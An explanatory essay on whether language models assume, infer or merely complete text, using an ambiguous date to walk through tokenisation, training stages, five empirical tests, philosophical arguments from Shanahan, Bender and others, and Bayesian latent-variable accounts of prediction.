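# Do language models assume, infer, or only complete text?

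## What do "complete", "infer" and "assume" mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, then train it further to behave as an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. These assistants often write "I assume you mean..." or "I infer from your message that...", and then give an answer that fits. People disagree about whether such phrases describe anything the model does. According to the text-completion view, a model only produces probable continuations, so the verbs "assume" and "infer" do not literally apply to it. Critics reply that producing a good continuation may itself require some inference.

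The answer to "What weekday is 05/06/2026?" depends on the date format. An American, who writes the month first, means 6 May 2026, a Wednesday. A British writer, who puts the day first, means 5 June 2026, a Friday. For example, *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026), which compares English and German number formats, gives 3/7/1986 as the English short form of 3 July 1986. A model can't tell from the question alone which date is meant. It can answer without stating its reading ("Wednesday"), state its reading and answer ("Reading this as 6 May, it's a Wednesday"), or ask the user which date they mean.

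Benchmark designers sometimes set the difference aside. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, asked models what date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, and accepted both 18 November 1997 (counting back from 5 April) and 17 December 1997 (from 4 May). That is fair to the models, but the score doesn't show which reading a model used or whether it mentioned that the date was ambiguous. At least among deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, asking the user seems to be less common than going ahead without asking. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that these agents often didn't ask a clarifying question even when they had recognised that the user's query lacked something.

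### From tokens to an answer

A model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A component called the tokeniser cuts the input into tokens before the model processes it, and it can cut dates in odd places. Bhatia and colleagues gave several tokenisers the string 10271606, for 27 October 1606. The tokeniser of OLMo, an openly available model, produced 10, 27, 16 and 06. Llama 3's produced 102, 716 and 06, which puts the two digits of the day into different tokens. The models handled dates with slashes or dashes better than eight-digit strings, but even then a model has to put the month together from pieces.

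The model converts the tokens into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which alters the numbers. The pattern of numbers at any point is the model's internal state. The last layer yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

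T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A low T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens and a high T spreads it out. Suppose that after the date question "Wednesday" gets 60%, "Friday" 30%, and all other tokens share the remaining 10% (these numbers are invented). The software then draws one token at random in those proportions. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* used that setting because it ran each sample only once, and a single random draw would have been a poor measure of the model's most probable output.

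The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. In the date example, with a 60/30 split, ten runs of the same question would give about six Wednesdays and three Fridays, so one answer is little evidence of whether the model has a settled reading. If the model writes "Wednesday" and then adds "I took this to mean 6 May", the explanation continues a text that already contains "Wednesday", so it cannot have helped to produce that word.

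### What each stage of training optimises

Base training adjusts a model to minimise −log p, summed over the training set, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a model of ordinary size, that set contains trillions of tokens. The resulting base model has learned to continue a text with whatever comes next in text of that kind. Given the date question, it may answer, or it may continue with another question, as if the text were a quiz sheet.

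Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), pre-training (another name for base training) gives the model broad competence in language and knowledge of the world, and post-training adapts it to follow instructions and behave helpfully. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international assessment of AI, notes that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training.

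Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers need examples of good responses for this step. The model learns to predict the next token in the same way as in base training, but the text now consists of example answers that somebody chose. If those answers ask which date is meant whenever a date is ambiguous, the model will tend to ask too.

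After that, developers often train the model on preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they supply a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO uses a fixed set of these pairs and does not generate new answers during training.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it generates itself. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a common version called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of complete responses to one question and training judges each by its reward relative to the rest of the group. Suppose a model gives four replies to the date question, two saying Wednesday and two saying Friday, and the answer key says Wednesday. The Wednesday replies score 1, the Friday replies score 0, and the group average is 0.5. Training then raises the probability of everything in the Wednesday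 replies, including any words before the answer, and lowers the probability of the Friday replies. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer, which Liu and Qian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, call a verifiable reward. Either way, the training target is not the next token of an existing document. The model still writes one token at a time, but training has adjusted its token probabilities based on the rewards for whole responses.

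If graders favour replies that state how they read the request, the model will write more such statements, whether or not they affect the answer. *Kanana* (Bak et al., 2025) gives a small example of how the stages of training change what a model writes. Bak and colleagues asked a model from the Korean company Kakao to convert four dates to year/month/day format: 12/31/2021, 31-12-21, 01/02/2022 and 02-01-22. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote a short program and explained that it assumes month-first order for dates with slashes. After DPO, it wrote a similar program and added a note, but only about the dates with dashes. After a further round of preference training, it listed the converted dates directly. It warned that the year in the dashed dates was uncertain, but turned 01/02/2022 into 2 January without comment.

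Many current models also write a reasoning trace, text that comes before the answer. Developers call these reasoning models, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes them as generating and comparing several outcomes before they select a final answer. The model generates the trace token by token, as it does the answer, and each word becomes input for the words that follow, so an interpretation stated in the trace could influence the answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for whether the trace reflects what produced the answer. Users may never see the trace. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, counts the hidden chain of thought as privileged information that the assistant should not disclose. When a user sees only "Wednesday", the model may have written its assumption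 in a hidden trace or not written it at all.

### Completing, inferring, assuming

To complete text is to produce the next token from the tokens so far. Language models that generate text token by token write every word this way. The dispute is over whether they only complete text or can also infer or assume while doing so.

Inferring is reaching a conclusion from other information because that information supports it. The dates in the Kakao prompt include 12/31/2021, which must put the month first because there is no thirty-first month. People who write a list of dates with slashes usually stick to one order, so this is a reason to read 01/02/2022 as 2 January. A model that converts the date this way for that reason has made an inference. If it does so because American dates are common in its training text, it has not used the list, even though the output is the same. Philosophers dispute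 exactly what "because" requires in this definition.

An assumption is something taken as given that the input does not settle and that the answer depends on. Suppose a user asks what weekday a date falls on. 13/06/2026 can only be day-first, since there is no month 13. 05/05/2026 could be read in either order, but both readings give the same Tuesday. Only a date like 05/06/2026, where the order is unclear and changes the weekday, requires an assumption about order. A model can also infer and assume at once. A user's mention of a flight to Manchester is some evidence for day-first dates but not proof, so a model that then answers "Friday" has inferred that the day probably comes first and assumed that it does.

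Engineers have long used "assume" more loosely. *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* describes a program that uses fixed rules, not a language model, to pull dates out of documents. When it reads 01/02/03, the program looks for other dates in the same document. If it finds 12/31/03, it switches to month-first and returns 2 January. Otherwise, its makers write, "we assume the default format DMY" (day, month, year). Here "we" refers to the people, who assumed something about documents, while the program has a setting that a user can change.

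At the least, a language model might have an unstated default of this kind, where it regularly answers as if one reading were correct without mentioning it. Developers plan for some of these defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" behaviour when nobody has specified a preference. Other defaults come from the training text without anyone choosing them. Wen and colleagues attribute much of what their research agents filled in to priors learned in training, which can differ from what the user wanted.

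A stated assumption is one that the model writes down, in the answer or in the trace. A supposition made for argument's sake, such as "Suppose the day comes first; then it is a Friday", looks similar but doesn't commit the writer to any view of what the user meant. The reply "Wednesday if you write the month first, Friday if you write the day first" contains two suppositions and no assumption about order. If the user then says "Put it in my calendar", a model that has assumed an order can pick a day, but a model that has only made suppositions still has to ask.

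### Five tests

Definitions do not settle whether a given model assumes anything. For that one needs observations that could come out either way, and five are useful:

1. The answer fits only one reading.
2. The model states the reading.
3. Changing the stated reading changes the answer.
4. An internal state carries the reading, and changing that state changes the answer.
5. The model uses the reading across tasks and drops it when a reason against it appears.

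A useful comparison for a real model is an imaginary pure text-completer, a system that has learned which words tend to follow which but has no internal representation of the date itself.

A model passes test 1 by answering "Wednesday", which is true of 6 May and false of 5 June. The pure text-completer can pass too, and even a program that named weekdays at random would say Wednesday or Friday two times in seven. An answer may also be a mistake. In 2025 Bhatia and colleagues measured 57% accuracy on date arithmetic for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a model that weak might read the date as 6 May, miscount, and say "Friday". So a tester should first write both dates out in words, check that the model gets both weekdays right, and then ask the ambiguous version many times.

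Test 2 checks whether the model writes words such as "Reading this as 6 May". The pure text-completer passes easily, because people often write such words and a system trained on their text will reproduce them. Developers also ask models to do this. For example, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Passing therefore shows only that the model has the habit of stating a reading. Failing also shows little, since a model may rely on a reading it never mentions.

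In test 3, the experimenter stops the model after it begins its trace with "The user writes the month first, so this is 6 May", changes the sentence to "The user writes the day first, so this is 5 June", and lets the model continue. If the answer moves from Wednesday to Friday, the model passes. If it stays at Wednesday, the statement had no effect and the model's reading of the date came from something else. In practice, a model's answer need not follow the assumption stated next to it. In the first Kakao reply, the program and the explanation both put the month first, but the output that the model listed for 01/02/2022 was 2022/02/01, which is day-first. That output cannot have come from running the program, which would have printed 2022/01/02. This is one reply from an appendix, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

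The pure text-completer would probably pass test 3, at least with common dates. "5 June 2026" and "Friday" appear together in ordinary writing, and a system that tracks such pairings would answer according to the edited sentence. A pass shows that the written reading affects the answer, but not whether the model would have had any reading without the sentence.

Test 4 examines the model's internal state. An ordinary program stores its reading of the input in a labelled place. For example, the date-processing software behind *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) first turns every date into a year, a month and a day, and a programmer can inspect or overwrite each of them. A language model has no such labels, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from the internal state. Bhatia and colleagues used probes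 to study a related question. They gave four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model pairs of dates in different formats and trained probes to tell whether the two dates were the same day. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probe reached 80% accuracy by layer 4 in the largest model but only by layer 12 in the smallest.

That is half of what test 4 needs, and for a simpler fact, because it shows only that information about dates is present. A full pass would require a probe that separates month-first from day-first readings of 05/06/2026, followed by steering, which means altering the internal state while the model runs. Steering towards the day-first reading, with the prompt unchanged, should change the answer from Wednesday to Friday. It should also change the answer from May to June when the question is about the month, since otherwise the steering may only have made the word "Friday" more likely.

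The pure text-completer fails test 4 by construction because it has no representation of the reading. A model that passes is therefore not a pure text-completer, but it could still be predicting text, since a good predictor might need to represent the reading to predict well.

In test 5, the model has to use the same reading of a date for several tasks. If it reads 05/06/2026 as 6 May, it should say that the day is a Wednesday, count five days from 1 May, and write "6 May" on the invitation. Suppose the user then adds, "They told me to come that day, though they're closed on Wednesdays." This sentence contains no date, but it is evidence against 6 May, so the model should switch to 5 June, correct the count to 35 days and rewrite the invitation. A remark about the weather should not make it switch, and neither should a bare "Are you sure?", which puts pressure on the model but gives no reason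 to prefer 5 June.

A text-completer can pass parts of this. Consistent text is more probable than inconsistent text, so it will tend to repeat "6 May" once that date appears in the text. The rule-based date program can even drop its default when given good evidence, but only evidence of a kind its programmers wrote a rule for. Test 5 gets harder to pass in these ways as the tasks and the reasons become more varied and less like the training data. Developers have their own reason to want that variety, because, as OpenAI concedes, a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

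## Does training on next-token prediction settle the question?

Nobody would need the five tests if a model's training already ruled out assuming and inferring. Many people who hold the text-completion view think that it does. Developers train the model to predict the next token, so a model that writes "I assume you mean 6 May" has predicted some tokens and assumed nothing. That sentence runs several steps together. Written out, they are:

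1. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model estimates which token is likely to come next in human text, and does nothing else.
2. The model therefore writes "I assume you mean 6 May" because those words are a likely continuation.
3. To assume that a user means 6 May is to take something to be true of that user, which is different from registering that certain words are likely.
4. A system that only estimates likely words can't take anything to be true, since it has nothing but words to compare its words with.

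So the model doesn't assume anything, and by parallel steps it doesn't infer anything either.

### The case for each step

Shanahan (2022) defends most of these steps in *Talking About Large Language Models*. On Shanahan's account, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are most likely to follow that string in the public body of human text, though the question seems to be about history. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions, so the difference doesn't show. Likewise, someone who types "What weekday is 05/06/2026?" would be asking which words tend to follow such a question.

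Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. He compares it to a nursery rhyme: someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact. The comparison proves that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but not that a model which writes "Burundi" has only knowledge of words.

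That requires the last step, which he defends against people who think a model may have developed something like belief while learning to predict. He writes that a model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sentences it predicts, because the model has no access to an external reality and no way to check its words with other speakers. This is doubtful for weekdays. The calendar follows from a few rules, so a mechanism that gave the right weekday for dates no text mentions would be sensitive to the truth without access to the world. The claim is more plausible for what the user meant by a date, since no rule determines whether this user writes the month first.

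Shanahan finds reasoning harder to dismiss than belief. Logic works whatever the subject is, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to its reasoning. He objects instead that the reasoning isn't guaranteed to be correct. A theorem prover's steps mirror the logic of the problem, while a language model imitates well-formed arguments and is often right. To trust it fully, someone would have to examine the model's internals and find a mechanism that follows the logic, which is an empirical requirement close to test 4. His case against belief therefore applies to how the model settled on 6 May, and much less to how it got from 6 May to Wednesday.

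Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, support the last step with an argument about training data. They argue that a model learns only the form of language, without the meanings that speakers attach to it. Its text, they say, has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Readers miss this, in their account, because they form a partial picture of a text's writer even when nobody wrote it. On this view, a user who reads "I assume you mean 6 May" imagines someone doing the assuming. Bender and colleagues call a system that strings forms together by probability, without reference to meaning, a stochastic (random) parrot. They were writing about GPT-3 and its predecessors.

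Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a more recent and more mathematical version. A model has a finite vocabulary and reads a limited number of tokens at once, so one can describe it as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule κ that assigns to each context x a probability distribution over the next token. Training moves κ towards the frequencies in the text. It does not require κ to respect logic. If κ did, rewording a question without changing its logic would leave the distribution almost unchanged. With t(x) as the reworded question:

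V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε

V is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and ε is a small number. Suppose a model gives "Friday" 90% and "Saturday" 10% after "What weekday is 5 June 2026?", but 70% and 30% after "On which day of the week does 5 June 2026 fall?" The probability of each day differs by 0.2, so the distance is half of 0.4, or 0.2. The training objective doesn't guarantee a small distance, and Højer cites several studies in which models contradict themselves.

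Calling a language model a Markov kernel doesn't rule out that it calculates, because the description also fits programs that do. A calendar program that reads a limited number of characters and puts probability 1 on the correct weekday is a Markov kernel too. Højer rejects the word "reasoning" but keeps "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample. Every language model infers in that sense, whether or not it ever reaches a conclusion because the evidence supports it.

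### What Shanahan says he meant

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects readers' interpretation of his line "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction" as a verdict on what models can ever be. He regrets having written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as". Following Wittgenstein, he is writing about how people should use words. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always the right word for what a model says, even where it would be right for a person who said the same thing.

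Shanahan thinks the word "belief" fits naturally when, for example, somebody asks whether a pot is full and you walk over, look in and report what you found. A bare model, which only turns tokens into probabilities, is far from that case. A chatbot built on it is a little closer, though Shanahan would not say it has beliefs in the full sense even if it talked as well as a person. The word becomes more apt as a system gains sight, then the ability to fetch web pages and run code, then a body or an avatar that moves about. The same next-token predictor could be at the core of all these systems, so the training objective can't explain why the word fits some of them better than others.

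A plain chatbot can't look into a pot, but it can ask the user whether the date means 6 May or 5 June and change its answer to fit the reply. Shanahan could object that the reply reaches the chatbot only as more text. But a letter is also text, and a person who corrects a misreading after getting a letter has certainly dropped an assumption.

### Play-Doh and genes

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reply to Shanahan's original wording in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They distinguish the claim that a model only predicts tokens from the claim that it is a stochastic parrot, because parrots copy sounds without predicting anything, and a next-token predictor might in principle use words with their meanings.

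One argument is that anyone who wants to be strict about what a model really does could go further than tokens and say that it only multiplies numbers. People don't say this because developers adjusted the numbers to predict tokens, and what a thing is depends partly on what its makers shaped it to do. That can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer turned it into a toy by adding colours and moulds and selling it as one. Many people use WD-40, a water displacer, as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have reworked the basic formula for that purpose, so it is still a water displacer. Post-training reworks a model to answer questions and give advice, so an assistant is more like Play-Doh.

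The comparison doesn't apply to base models. They haven't been retrained to answer questions, so a user who gets "Wednesday" out of one is using it for something it wasn't made to do. The text-completion view of base models is therefore unchanged.

Even for assistants, a change of function doesn't show that the model assumes anything. Shanahan points out that one can think of a model trained on human preferences as equivalent to a base model whose training set included a great deal of extra text by raters and users. Suppose two such models assign the same probability to every token and have the same internal states. By their histories, one is a question-answerer and the other a predictor, yet every test of whether they assume 6 May would give the same result for both. A function does provide a standard of error. If a user who meant 5 June gets the answer "Wednesday", a predictor may have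 done its job perfectly, because that was the more likely word, whereas an assistant has failed. This standard matters because an assumption must be able to turn out wrong. But the rule-based date extractor with its day-first default can also fail at its job, and in that case the engineers made the assumption.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also argue that token prediction alone doesn't explain what a model can do, and this argument covers base models as well. They draw a comparison with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams first set out and Richard Dawkins popularised. They argue that this view leaves out too much by treating genes as the only things natural selection works on. Some "selfish" genetic elements spread copies of themselves while disrupting the genome they sit in, and to understand this a biologist has to look at selection on the whole genome as well as on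 the gene. Similarly, a model assembles its text token by token, but what it has learned includes relations among many tokens, such as which noun a pronoun refers to. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The fact that both predict tokens doesn't explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but can't tell anyone how to whisk an egg.

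A defender of the text-completion view can easily explain why a model trained on American text says "Wednesday" and one trained on British text says "Friday": a different date order was common in each model's training text. Saying that a model assumes a date order becomes useful when it explains something those frequencies don't, such as a pass on test 5, where a model revises all its answers about the date once it has a reason to. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also cite attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on many earlier tokens, as a sign that it does more than predict, but a prediction from a long context is still a prediction. They conclude that models have learned syntactic and "(possibly) semantic" structure, which falls some way short of assuming.

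### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call the leap to "and does nothing else" the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some capacity merely because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony, and a brain can be described as firing nerve cells, yet it thinks. The argument is valid only with added evidence that a system of this kind can't have the capacity.

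In their 2026 survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the argument from next-token training. It overlooks post-training, and it treats the objective a system was trained on as a full description of what the system does. The second mistake also affects arguments about base models. We know from the objective only that the model has learned to put high probability on "Wednesday" where "Wednesday" tends to come next. It could do that because the string appeared in its training data, or because it interprets the date as 6 May and computes the weekday.

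The slogan "it's just predicting the next token" commits the fallacy. Shanahan and Bender and colleagues mostly avoid it because they also name something a predictor lacks, either a way to check its words or a listener. Whether a model lacks these, and whether it needs them to assume something, are separate questions.

### Explaining the words away

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine how sceptics use such facts to explain away apparent signs of a mind. Two of the four authors work at Google. The paper calls an argument etiological when it starts from the causes of a behaviour, either the training or the computation that produced the output.

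Some arguments from how models are trained hold that mental states aren't needed to explain what models write. Applied to the date question, the argument is that the model writes "I assume" because people often write it in the training text, so an actual assumption would add nothing to the explanation. This works only if accepting the explanation from training means rejecting the one from assumptions, and the explanation from training is the better of the two.

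Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues doubt that explaining a model's answer as next-token prediction rules out explaining it as an assumption or inference. When a woman says "Friday", most people accept both an explanation in terms of her nerve cells and one in terms of how she read the date. A sceptic must either deny that people make assumptions or say why models are different. A model trained on prediction can also have learned to reason, since prediction covers many tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting what follows "5 June 2026 falls on a" is a calendar problem.

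They also doubt that the explanation from training is better. It is simpler, but it fits any output afterwards and predicts none in advance. The hypothesis that a model has taken the date to be 6 May predicts the agreement across tasks that test 5 looks for. A sceptic might answer that the training explanation predicts failure when someone rewords the task. The authors reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns, and that next-token training is compatible with both this hypothesis and its opposite.

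They concede that when a model reports conscious experience, the explanation from training plausibly does compete, because the training text is full of such reports. They don't discuss "I assume you mean 6 May", but the same is true of that phrase, which is why test 2 is so easy to pass. The explanation from training has less force against a run of answers that all fit 6 May.

Other arguments from training history hold that a model cannot have mental states. Bender and colleagues, for example, deny that a language model has any model of the reader. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that models may well learn to represent what people want, particularly from training on human preferences. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claims that next-word prediction sometimes leads models to infer part of what a writer believes and intends. This shifts the burden of proof but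 doesn't settle the matter, because a model could learn to ask clarifying questions because graders like them, without representing any grader. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues also give a stronger reply, which is that nobody yet knows which kinds of history a mind requires.

Sceptics can also point to models' failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect memorised answers. Bender and colleagues made this kind of argument, citing experiments in which models did worse once researchers removed accidental clues from language-understanding tests. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept the method but warn against using it hastily. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have received the word as tokens rather than separate letters, and a model's trouble with 10271606 may have a similar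 explanation. People also make systematic errors. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

They propose only that it would be legitimate to credit a model with belief in the sense used by some respectable theories that set a low bar for it, if the model met their conditions. Such a theory might require, for example, only an internal state that has content and plays the right causal role in behaviour. They also count people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots as defeasible evidence. This will not persuade anyone who agrees with Bender and colleagues, who regard that readiness as an illusion. Researchers would also still need to find out whether a given model has a state that represents "6 May" and causes it to produce "Wednesday".

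### What reward does to the premise

The claim that a model only estimates how human text continues is out of date for assistants. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of a dirty joke. A model may be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word but still write a different punchline because its developers trained it not to swear, so its output is no longer a forecast of the text.

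Shanahan thought in 2022 that training on raters' preferences changed little. His example was an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half detests. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or abuse with equal probability, but after preference training it might write "well-known politician". Shanahan says the model is still answering a question about likely words, but now about likely words that users and raters would approve of. That describes preference training fairly well. It fits less well when the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer, because no rater is approving the words.

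The date question shows how far the two kinds of training can diverge. Suppose that 60% of the texts containing the question continue with "Wednesday" and 40% with "Friday", and let p be the probability that the model gives to "Wednesday". Base training minimises the average loss:

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, this is smallest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. At p = 0.9 it is 0.98. Training on prediction therefore favours a model that keeps both readings open in the proportions of the text, and penalises one that settles on 6 May. Suppose instead that the model must name one weekday and receives a reward of 1 when it matches the date the user meant, and that 60% of users put the month first. The average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. This reward pushes the model towards saying "Wednesday" every time, although developers usually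 add terms that limit the effect. A model trained this way would regularly answer as if the month came first, and that default would match no frequency in its training text.

Such a default is still not much of an assumption, since the date extractor has one too. Reward does add a comparison with something other than likely words, such as a calendar or a user's satisfaction. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that this comparison can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because post-training keeps the states that help the model be accurate. If so, such a state could be wrong about the date, as an assumption can. But the comparison happens only during training, and the argument shows what reward could produce, not what it has produced in any particular model.

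### What follows from the objective

Training on next-token prediction tends to push a model to use anything in the context that improves its predictions. If texts that mention Manchester mostly put the day first, a model lowers its loss by shifting probability from "Wednesday" to "Friday" when the user mentions a flight to Manchester. But two methods that give the same probabilities have the same loss, so a bare association between "Manchester" and day-first dates would do as well as an estimate of where the user lives, at least until a case came up in which they gave different answers.

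The architecture of transformers, the networks behind most language models, sets firmer limits. According to Millière and Buckner, mathematicians can prove that a transformer can't solve some problems under given constraints. When a problem requires many sequential steps, a model may be unable to solve it in a single pass through its layers but able to solve it by writing out intermediate steps. These results limit what a model can work out before writing its first word, but they don't show that it works out nothing.

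Millière and Buckner also describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which a network's method changed while its training task stayed the same. A transformer learned to trace variables through symbolic programs, where one variable may take its value from another, and that one from a third. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents, but later it had a general procedure that worked for any variables and values. Knowing the task was therefore not enough to tell which method the network was using. Wu and colleagues found out by changing its internal states and observing the effect on its output. This network was trained on a formal task, and an assistant may handle dates quite differently.

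## What must a model work out to predict text well?

The training objective doesn't specify how a model should predict text, but some text is hard to predict without working something out. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known example in a talk with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody to reveal the culprit and says "that person's name is", and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that as a network gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing.

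Huang added that naming the murderer takes "a fair amount of reasoning". Sutskever answered that reasoning isn't a well-defined concept. He said that asking a network to think out loud helped a lot, but that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

The example works for a perfect predictor, which would use every clue, but training pushes a real model less strongly toward solving the crime. With five equally likely suspects, a model that can't solve the crime gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.2, for a loss of −log 0.2, or 1.61. Solving the crime removes almost all of that loss. But a novel has something like 100,000 tokens, so the saving is about 0.000016 per token, far less than a model gains from learning grammar. There are also easier ways to predict the name. Fictional detectives usually explain the solution before they name anyone, and a model can learn that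 the obvious suspect is rarely guilty.

Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network which compresses text well enough ends up with some representation of the process that produced it. His evidence includes an early OpenAI experiment in which a small network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether the review was favourable. Nobody had labelled the reviews, but unhappy customers use different words from happy ones, so the distinction helped with prediction.

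The customer's opinion is a latent variable, an unobserved fact that the probability of the text depends on. In the date question, the latent variable is the order in which the user writes dates.

### The mixture formula

If z is a latent variable, the probability of the next token is

P(next | context) = sum over z of P(next | context, z) × P(z | context)

The probability of the next token is a weighted average over the possible values of a latent variable z. For each value, take the probability the token would have if that value were true, and weight it by the probability of the value given the text so far. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the weights "infer latent" and the token probabilities "condition on the latent".

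Here is the date question with invented numbers. Suppose that 70% of users who ask such questions put the month first and 30% put the day first. Suppose also that 5% of the month-first users write British spellings in a short message (some Canadians do both), against 30% of the day-first users. Now a user writes: "I need the colour scheme ready by 05/06/2026. What weekday is that?" The word "colour" is evidence about the date:

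P(British spelling) = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.035 + 0.09 = 0.125

P(month-first | British spelling) = 0.035 / 0.125 = 0.28

If the model never miscounts, it outputs "Wednesday" exactly when the month comes first, so the probability of "Wednesday" falls from 0.70 to 0.28 and that of "Friday" rises from 0.30 to 0.72. This way of revising a probability on new evidence is Bayes' rule, and researchers call a system that follows it Bayesian.

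A second British spelling in the same message should change the estimate only slightly. Repeating the calculation with 0.28 would give 0.06, but that counts the evidence twice, because somebody who writes "colour" will probably write "favourite" too, whichever way they write dates. A good predictor would need a broader latent variable that explains both spelling and date order, such as where the writer went to school.

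The formula holds for any probabilities and any choice of z, so giving "Wednesday" a probability of 0.28 does not show that a model represents the date order. As with the flight to Manchester, a simple association between "colour" and "Friday" could produce the same number. To find out which methods networks learn, researchers train small ones on artificial text whose latent variables they know.

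### Small networks and known latent variables

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the formula to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 rates "Polish" the most likely next word, although its developers never trained it specifically to learn from examples. They propose that it learned to do this from documents that keep to one pattern. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that recognises the pattern predicts the rest better. Each example in a prompt makes one pattern more probable, until the others have little effect on the prediction.

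They proved that this works for one kind of artificial text. Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens, and the latent variable is which machine produced the document. The proof assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly. It also assumes that each example provides enough evidence to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, since ordinary documents don't string unrelated examples together.

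Xie and colleagues then trained real networks on about ten million tokens from five such machines. With 64 examples in the prompt, a four-layer transformer completed 60% of the test items correctly and a sixteen-layer one 85%. In-context learning failed when all the training text came from a single machine, which gave the network no latent values to tell apart. It also failed when the prompts came from machines the network had never seen.

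Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. This fits Bayesian inference badly, because the order of independent examples carries no information about the task. They ran this test on the four-layer network, which had fitted its training text less well than the larger ones, so a poor fit may be part of the reason. They note that GPT-3 is also sensitive to order.

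*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things a predictor has to work out. During training, it has to learn how the text is produced, for instance that Americans put the month first in dates. Then, for each new text, it has to work out which situation it is in, for instance whether this user puts the month first. The researchers looked inside trained networks to test the second. At each point in a text, an ideal predictor has a belief state, which is a probability for every hidden state that the machine generating the text might be in.

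One example is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, over and over. An observer who starts watching partway through doesn't know the machine's position in this cycle, so they give each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the next token is 1. The first position never emits a 1, the second always does, and the random one does half the time. The observer multiplies each position's probability by its chance of emitting a 1, which gives 0, 1/3 and 1/6, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives 0, 2/3 and 1/3. So the machine has probably just emitted its fixed 1 and will emit a random digit next.

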